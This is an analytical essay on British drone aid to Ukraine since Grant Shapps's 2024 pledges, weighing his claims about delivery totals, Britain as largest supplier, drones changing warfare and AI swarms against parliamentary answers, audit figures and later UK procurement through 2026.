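On 22 February 2024 Shapps told the Commons that Britain had sent "over 4,000" drones. On 20 May his procurement minister, James Cartlidge, told MPs that Britain had delivered 4,000, with "many more on their way in the coming months" (Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (2024)). Taken literally, these figures mean the total had not risen in three months. Cartlidge may have been repeating an old figure, and the money for the new package became available only in April. Either way, most or all of the 4,000 drones had reached Ukraine before the package began, so they are not evidence that it was working.

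That evidence comes from the Labour ministers who followed. Britain delivered more than 10,000 drones in 2024, according to the UK government's *Tenfold increase in UK drone deliveries for Ukraine at 50-nation Ukraine summit* (2025). Luke Pollard, a junior defence minister, told Parliament in May 2025 that Britain had delivered drones worth over £325 million in the 2024–25 financial year (Parallel Parliament's *Ukraine* (2025)). Labour had little reason to flatter a Conservative programme, although by then it was claiming the deliveries as its own. Britain seems to have met both of the headline figures Shapps promised.

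His promise of 1,000 one-way attack drones is more doubtful. In July 2025 a former defence minister asked how many drones of each type Britain had sent since the invasion. Pollard replied that the total was over 70,000, including "hundreds of long-range attack drones", and withheld the details for security reasons (Parallel Parliament's *Ukraine* (2025)). Shapps had promised 1,000 in 2024 alone. Pollard may have used "hundreds" loosely, and he listed loitering munitions separately, which can overlap with one-way attack drones. Still, his answer suggests that deliveries fell short in one of the costliest parts of the package.

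The International Fund for Ukraine, the older and larger pool that Britain runs, also had delays. Shapps praised it in his February statement for supplying drones among other equipment. The National Audit Office found that by July 2024 the fund had signed contracts for £729 million of its £926 million but had spent only £254 million. In May 2024, to save time, its managers stopped asking suppliers around the world for expressions of interest before placing contracts.

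### "Ad hoc announcements"

Healey, then Labour's defence spokesman, supported the aid but objected to how ministers presented it. After Shapps's statement on 22 February, Healey asked him to go beyond "these ad hoc announcements" and set out a fuller plan for military aid. He also asked whether all of the £2.5 billion would go to Ukraine or some would pay for British operations at NATO bases.

Shapps replied that Umerov and President Volodymyr Zelensky wanted to work with Britain privately on the £2.5 billion, and that there were "strategic reasons" for not publishing a plan. He said Britain spent the published amount and more. Secrecy has military value when Russia could learn from a schedule which weapons to expect and when. But two weeks later Shapps himself published the number of one-way attack drones Ukraine would get and the year it would get them, which revealed more than a plan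 setting out spending by broad category would have.

Healey's suspicion about the money had some basis. The auditors' figures for 2023–24 include £475 million for the ministry's own activities in support of Ukraine and against Russia, such as staff and infrastructure. The ministry had paid such costs from its ordinary budget the year before. The headline total stayed roughly level between the two years, but spending on rapid purchases of equipment for Ukraine, including drones and other weapons, fell from nearly £1.6 billion to £820 million.

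After becoming Defence Secretary, Healey presented allies with a plan for Ukraine's defence in 2025. Pollard's answer that July showed that Healey's department was no more open than Shapps had been about the types of drone it sent.

### Was Britain the largest supplier?

Sunak's office said in January 2024 that the £200 million would produce "the largest delivery of drones to Ukraine from any nation". On 15 February Shapps said that committing the money was "making us Ukraine's largest drone supplier". A week later he told MPs that the money made Britain Ukraine's "biggest drone partner", and also that it would let Britain "become" the largest supplier. At that point Britain had sent about 4,000 drones and had only just announced the competition for more, so the claim was based on planned spending.

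It is unclear how the ministry could have checked this. The National Audit Office found that the ministry kept no records of its own on other countries' aid, apart from payments into the International Fund, and relied on data from the Kiel Institute, a German research body, for comparisons.

As a rough comparison, Britain's £325 million was worth about €390 million, just over a fifth of Latvia's €1.8 billion total for 2024. The Latvian figure covers only aerial drones, however, and without the £100 million for maritime equipment the British share falls to about 15%. Britain could be the largest donor in a group of 17 with that share, but another member could easily have given more, and the total excludes the United States. Britain's 10,000 drones were more than twice the nearly 5,000 that Latvia delivered in 2024, but Latvia had set aside only €20 million for drone aid that year, about a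 twentieth of the British budget.

Shapps was wrong to call Britain "Ukraine's largest drone supplier", because Ukraine's own factories made far more drones than any donor sent. Zelensky had set a target of a million drones for 2024, and the British package came to 1% of that. At the loss rate RUSI estimated for one stage of the war, a year of British deliveries would have replaced one month's losses. Britain may well have been the largest foreign government donor of drones in 2024, but Shapps offered no comparison to prove it.

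### British drone aid since Shapps

Healey raised the target tenfold in June 2025, to 100,000 drones for the 2025–26 financial year, with a budget of £350 million. That is £3,500 per drone, about a ninth of the average under Shapps's package, so most of the increase must have come from cheaper machines. In October the UK government's *UK and NATO nations ramp up response to Putin’s aggression in Ukraine* reported that more than 85,000 drones had been delivered in six months and £600 million had been spent that year. The spending was already far above the June budget. Britain and Ukraine were also developing an interceptor called Octopus, and the coalition expected to order around 35,000 interceptors.

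On 15 April Healey announced the next target, at least 120,000 drones during 2026 (UK government's *UK announces biggest ever drone package for Ukraine to push back Putin* (2026)). Deliveries have been slow. ForUA's *Велика Британія передала Україні 25 тисяч дронів* (2026) reported that on 8 September Wes Streeting, now Defence Secretary, said Britain had delivered just over 25,000, with thousands more to follow soon. To reach the target, Britain would have to deliver about 25,000 a month for the rest of the year, compared with about 14,000 a month during the six months that it publicised in 2025.

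In June 2026 ministers also promised to supply 150,000 Ukrainian-made drones by the end of the year, a departure from Shapps's emphasis on British factories. The drones were part of a £752 million package that also included air defence missiles and radars. The money comes from a loan to Ukraine backed by the proceeds of frozen Russian state assets, according to the UK government's *£750 million package to provide Ukraine with 150,000 drones*. It is unclear from the announcement whether any of these drones count towards the 120,000.

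On 18 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced £260 million for more than 1,000 long-range strike drones, some with a range of over 1,000 km, and for maritime, supply and surveillance drones. More than 80% of the money will pay for work in Britain, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *1000 long range strike drones announced for Ukraine* (2026).

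## What Shapps said the war showed about future warfare

On separate occasions between February and May 2024, Shapps said that drones were changing how wars are fought and let weak forces threaten strong ones cheaply. He argued that Britain should therefore put skills and technology ahead of extra soldiers, and that AI would bring the next big change.

### "Changing the face of modern warfare"

On 22 February Shapps told the Commons that drones "are changing the face of modern warfare". A month later he told the House of Commons Defence Committee that the war in Ukraine was "probably the first true drone war" and that he doubted there would ever be another war without heavy use of drones (*One-off session with the Secretary of State*, 2024). Jesse Norman, a Conservative on the committee, replied that there might be one, though not for a generation.

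His main reason was price. He told the committee that killing power usually gets more expensive with each generation of weapons, but that a drone costing a few thousand pounds can be extremely lethal. He gave the example of the £325 million drone package, a sum that would not have bought many missiles. The example fits his argument poorly because cheap FPVs accounted for only a small part of that money, but the argument does hold for FPVs.

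Cheap drones can be expensive to use if many are lost before reaching their targets. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Drone Strategy* (2024) describes "previously unseen levels" of electronic warfare in Ukraine and high losses of equipment. If one in ten £1,500 FPV drones gets through, each hit costs £15,000. That is still far less than the price of an armoured vehicle, but the cost per hit rises as jamming improves.

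Shapps knew about jamming and called electronic warfare "absolutely critical" in an interview that winter. His department responded by adapting quickly. The strategy describes companies using data from the front to make hundreds of changes to the hardware and software of drones for Ukraine, sometimes within hours. But Shephard's *Armed forces race to keep counter-UAS defences up to date* reports that armed forces are now buying counter-drone equipment faster because autonomous drones keep improving. Any one model of drone may therefore have an advantage only briefly.

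Much of what drones do is find targets for other weapons, such as artillery and missiles. Lieutenant General Sir Rob Magowan, who was responsible for the forces' future equipment and gave evidence beside Shapps, described a battlefield with many sensors at the front, most of them uncrewed, and a command network that passes targets to weapons further back. Magowan also warned against over-applying the lessons of Ukraine, because NATO would fight differently. One likely difference is that NATO would expect to use air power far more freely than either side has managed over Ukraine.

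### Small forces against large navies

Shapps told the Sea Power Conference on 14 May that big states with big navies had dominated the seas until recently. Ukraine had since damaged or destroyed almost 30% of the Black Sea Fleet. In the Red Sea, the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, were using inexpensive drones to threaten trade he valued at around a trillion dollars a year. He concluded that "we are operating in a new military age", according to the proceedings published by the Council on Geostrategy.

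He had explained the economics to the House of Commons Defence Committee in March. Warships in the Red Sea were firing expensive Sea Viper missiles at cheap drones, so even a successful shot could cost more than the drone it destroyed. A ship also carries a limited number of missiles, and an attacker with enough drones can try to exhaust them.

Shapps's evidence from the Black Sea is partly about missiles. He opened the May speech by describing a Storm Shadow hitting a Russian submarine, and he had told the committee that Storm Shadow was "not a particularly modern missile". An old and costly weapon from a rich ally did some of the damage, so this evidence shows little about what a weak force can do with cheap weapons alone.

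Geography is a bigger difficulty. The Black Sea is small enough for a sea drone to cross much of it, and Turkey's closure of the straits stopped Russia from replacing the larger ships it lost. The Red Sea is narrow, and ships using the Suez route have to pass close to the Houthis' coast. Neither case shows that drones could drive a fleet out of the open Atlantic, where they would first have to find moving ships across thousands of kilometres. Admiral Sir Ben Key, then head of the Royal Navy, wrote in his foreword to the conference proceedings that Russia would probably come out of the war with its navy "broadly intact".

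Navies can't avoid narrow waters altogether, though, because so much trade passes through straits. Shapps's claim is strong for coasts and chokepoints, but he didn't give evidence that it applies to the oceans. Even in the Red Sea, the British and American warships he mentioned had shot down the drones they engaged.

In the same speech he approved up to six Multi Role Support Ships, large crewed ships that land Royal Marines and their equipment. They would replace Britain's whole amphibious fleet and bring the number of ships and submarines in design, on order or under construction to 28. Yet three of the six major Russian losses between September 2023 and March 2024 were landing ships, and Shapps said little about how ships built to approach a hostile coast would survive the weapons he had just described. He could argue that the lesson is to protect such ships better, and that Britain still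 needs to put troops ashore.

Part of his answer was DragonFire, a British laser weapon that he said would arrive by 2027, five years early. The laser holds a beam on a drone until the heat disables it. Shapps told the committee that it had the potential to bring down a drone for £10 a shot, a figure that can't include the cost of the laser. Lasers also need a clear line of sight, lose power in fog and rain, and deal with one target at a time. The 2027 deadline has yet to arrive, but if DragonFire works as he hoped, it will reduce the cost advantage of drones on which his "new military age" depends.

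### Troops or technology

Shapps spoke to Church for *'We are actually bloody well leading this thing'*, an interview in the parliamentary magazine *The House*, when the British Army was due to shrink to a size last seen in the Napoleonic era. "It's not about having another 20,000 troops," he said. "It's about having the skills and the science." He said he wasn't against having more troops but asked what Britain would have to give up to pay for them.

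Russia's capture of the eastern Ukrainian town of Avdiivka that month weakened his argument. Healey told the Commons that its defenders "had the heart to fight but they did not have the ammunition". Church objected that technology can assist a war effort but troops sustain it. The loss of Avdiivka shows that Ukraine's drones, though not necessarily useless, had not made up for its shortage of shells.

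Members of the Defence Committee pressed the same point in March. Martin Docherty-Hughes, of the Scottish National Party, said Ukraine kept asking for more people, more ammunition and more time. He put Russian artillery fire at about 10,000 shells a day, against 2,000 from Ukraine. When Shapps cited the success in the Black Sea, the Conservative Richard Drax told him that "you don't need a ship to take land", because the infantry do that. Shapps replied that reopening the sea had revived exports, which helped Ukraine pay for weapons. His reply was a good defence of the naval campaign, but it did not address Drax's point about the need for infantry on land.

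Docherty-Hughes asked Shapps whether Ukraine's needs were old-fashioned, and he answered "Half and half". He said Ukraine needed people and a lot more artillery ammunition, and also needed to use its advantage in drones. This was more careful than his position in the interview, and it fits the evidence better.

Shapps argued differently about Britain, saying that it is an island and would fight Russia only alongside its NATO allies. To reassure the committee, he listed the alliance's advantages over Russia, including four times as many tanks, three times as many submarines and 16 times as many aircraft carriers, but he didn't mention drones. He was judging military strength by the number of tanks and ships, although he had complained in the interview that people judged it by the size of the army.

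Shapps was responding to Magowan, who had just agreed that Britain could not fight Russia for more than a couple of months because it lacked ammunition and reserves of equipment. More soldiers would not have solved that problem, and neither would better technology without the stocks to keep it in use.

### AI drone swarms

Shapps made his most specific prediction in his February statement, when he said the drone coalition would develop AI swarm technology, "which will surely be critical in the next phase of this war". Drones in a swarm share information and divide up tasks through software, so one person can direct many of them. This would help an army short of pilots. However, the drones usually have to communicate with one another, which gives jammers another link to attack.

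Since then, AI guidance, which is simpler than swarming, has spread. The best evidence in Shapps's favour is Tugendhat's figure that half the drones Ukraine bought in 2025 were meant to have some AI guidance, but a drone can use such software without belonging to a swarm.

Fibre-optic cable and mesh networks, the other answers to jamming, have not needed swarms either. A swarm might also use a mesh network, but relaying a signal is much easier for drones than deciding together which of them attacks which target. Shapps was right to expect AI to matter more, but the spread of guidance software does not show that swarms became critical. He gave no date or measure by which to judge his prediction about swarms.

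### The Defence Drone Strategy

James Cartlidge, the procurement minister, launched the Defence Drone Strategy on the day of Shapps's February statement. In *New UK strategy to deliver drones to armed forces*, the Ministry of Defence promised at least £4.5 billion over ten years for British forces. The strategy puts the figure at "over £4.6 billion" and says the ministry "already" had this investment, which suggests that most or all of the money came from existing plans.

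Spread evenly over ten years, £4.5 billion is £450 million a year, or less than 1% of the £55.6 billion that Shapps expected Britain to spend on defence in 2024–25. The new Dreadnought nuclear submarines, by comparison, were to cost up to £41 billion. Shapps also promised to reserve at least 5% of the defence budget for research and development. That would be about £2.8 billion a year, but it would have to cover every kind of military technology.

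Shapps described the strategy's funding wrongly in the Commons, where he said the strategy was "backed by at least £200 million" that the Prime Minister had recently announced. That money was for Ukraine, and the ministry's press release kept it separate from a much larger budget for Britain's own forces. He may have treated the two sums as one because the strategy's first priority was to supply Ukraine, but MPs relying on his statement would not have learned of the larger budget.

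The strategy has four aims: faster buying, a more resilient drone industry, common digital standards and a culture of innovation. Much of it depends on "spiral development", or buying an early version that works and upgrading it repeatedly. Cartlidge wrote in the introduction that drones would increasingly provide the "mass" of British forces. This meant drones would make up some of the numbers that Shapps did not want to supply with soldiers.

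Critics found the strategy thin. Salisbury CND's *MoD publish new UK 'Drone Strategy' and its embarrassing, superficial nonsense* (2024) carried criticism from Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns against drone warfare. The group said that without its pictures and glossary, the document came to about four pages, much of them "management speak". Drone Wars UK would probably have disliked any such strategy, but readers can check its complaint about substance against the document, which sets no target for the number of drones and no deadline for delivering them. The ministry promises industry a "more predictable demand signal", meaning a clearer idea of future orders, but doesn't say what it would order.

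Magowan was no more specific when Norman asked him in March which existing equipment would lose funding to pay for the change. He said the forces would have to make hard choices, but declined to name them for commercial and security reasons.

### How few drones British forces have

Labour's 2025 Strategic Defence Review matched much of Shapps's argument. It recommended making autonomy and AI an "immediate priority", and the government earmarked £4 billion for autonomous systems, according to UK Defence Journal's *Britain eyes mass drone adoption in £5bn defence overhaul*. Ministers said the forces would adopt drones "in high numbers" but declined to say how many they would buy that year.

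Westminster Brief's *Drone Procurement* records the two parties arguing in the Commons in November 2025 over who had neglected British forces. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said he had left the military because it was not learning the lessons of Ukraine, and that its provision of drones was "exceptionally limited" after about two years of watching the war. During that time, Shapps was telling MPs that "we are already learning the lessons". Cartlidge, now in opposition, replied that, according to the government's own written answer, Labour had ordered only three drones for British forces in its first financial year.

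Other official figures are much higher. In December 2025 Luke Pollard, another defence minister, said the ministry had received over 1,500 drones in the past year, while Britain had delivered about 95,000 to Ukraine since July 2024 (Parallel Parliament). Pollard has also said the ministry had received more than 8,000 drones since July 2024, as part of over £450 million of spending that excluded aid to Ukraine (Allison, *UK has taken delivery of over 8000 drones since 2024*). More than £300 million of that went on research and development, leaving roughly £150 million for buying drones.

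These numbers can all be true, because Cartlidge was counting orders and Pollard deliveries, some of which may have come from orders placed under the Conservatives. But it is hard to judge either party's record, because ministers won't say what kinds of drone they bought. Parallel Parliament's *Uncrewed Systems* (2026) records that Carns declined, on security grounds, to say even what share of 5,400 drones bought in 2024 was for British forces. The significance of a total of 8,000 depends on whether most were attack drones or small training quadcopters.

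Budgets have grown since Shapps left. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) reports that the government's Defence Investment Plan, published in the summer of 2026, includes £5 billion for drones and over £5 billion for military AI over four years. The drone budget averages £1.25 billion a year, nearly three times the annual rate in the 2024 strategy, though the two plans may not count the same things. The £5 billion for drones is still less than 2% of the £298 billion the government plans to spend on defence over those years.

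Recent orders are modest. The Army is spending £16 million on 1,000 small British-built surveillance drones (Cawley, *British Army spends £16 million on 1,000 small drones*, 2026). They cost about £16,000 each, roughly ten times as much as the coalition's FPVs, although the Army expects to get them back. In November the ministry announced hundreds more drones as part of a £25 million package (Ministry of Defence, *Army buys hundreds more drones and electronic warfare kit*, 2026). A much larger deal, worth up to £400 million over ten years, covers at most 24 AR5 surveillance drones by 2029 to replace the Army's ageing Watchkeepers (Ministry of Defence, *Fleet of spy drones to equip British soldiers*).

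Carns, no longer a minister, says Britain is falling dangerously behind, according to PoliticsHome's *The UK Is Lagging Behind 'Everyone' In Drone Production, Warns Al Carns* (2026). "Everyone" looks like an exaggeration, at least for spending, since Shephard's *UK air focus* ranks Britain's military drone market third in Europe, though it also finds the spending low for the size of the economy, especially compared with the Baltic and eastern European states. Janes reports that all three services have taken only "the first steps". An industry body, Autonomous UK, blames inadequate funding and outdated regulations in Forces News' *UK falling behind in drone tech and more investment is needed*. Drone makers would gain from more funding, but Carns made much the same complaint while in government.

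### Shapps's work since leaving office

Shapps has since co-founded Cambridge Aerospace, which makes interceptor missiles to stop drones. In August 2025 the committee that vets former ministers' jobs cleared him to become the company's chairman. The Independent's *Ex-defence secretary allowed to work for missiles start-up* reported that he had to promise not to work on defence matters, and that MPs and experts criticised the decision. Shapps said he had helped to found the company "to help protect our skies", and that it would be "very good news" if its work saved lives in Ukraine.

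It is hard to see how the chairman of a missile company could stay out of defence. The condition looked even stranger after Healey announced on 10 April 2026 that Britain and Gulf states would buy the company's Skyhammer interceptor, which is designed to stop Shahed-type drones. The first deliveries were due in May (Fiorenza, 2026, *UK, Gulf states to procure Skyhammer interceptor UAVs*). By August, investors valued the company at $3.4 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Cambridge Aerospace raised $300M at a $3.4B valuation*). The government's order is not evidence that Shapps broke his promise or helped to win the contract.

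The company's business is consistent with the argument he made as minister, that defenders need something cheaper than a Sea Viper to fire at a cheap drone. It gives him a commercial interest in what he says about the drone threat now, but it was founded after the Conservatives lost power, so it cannot explain what he said in 2024.
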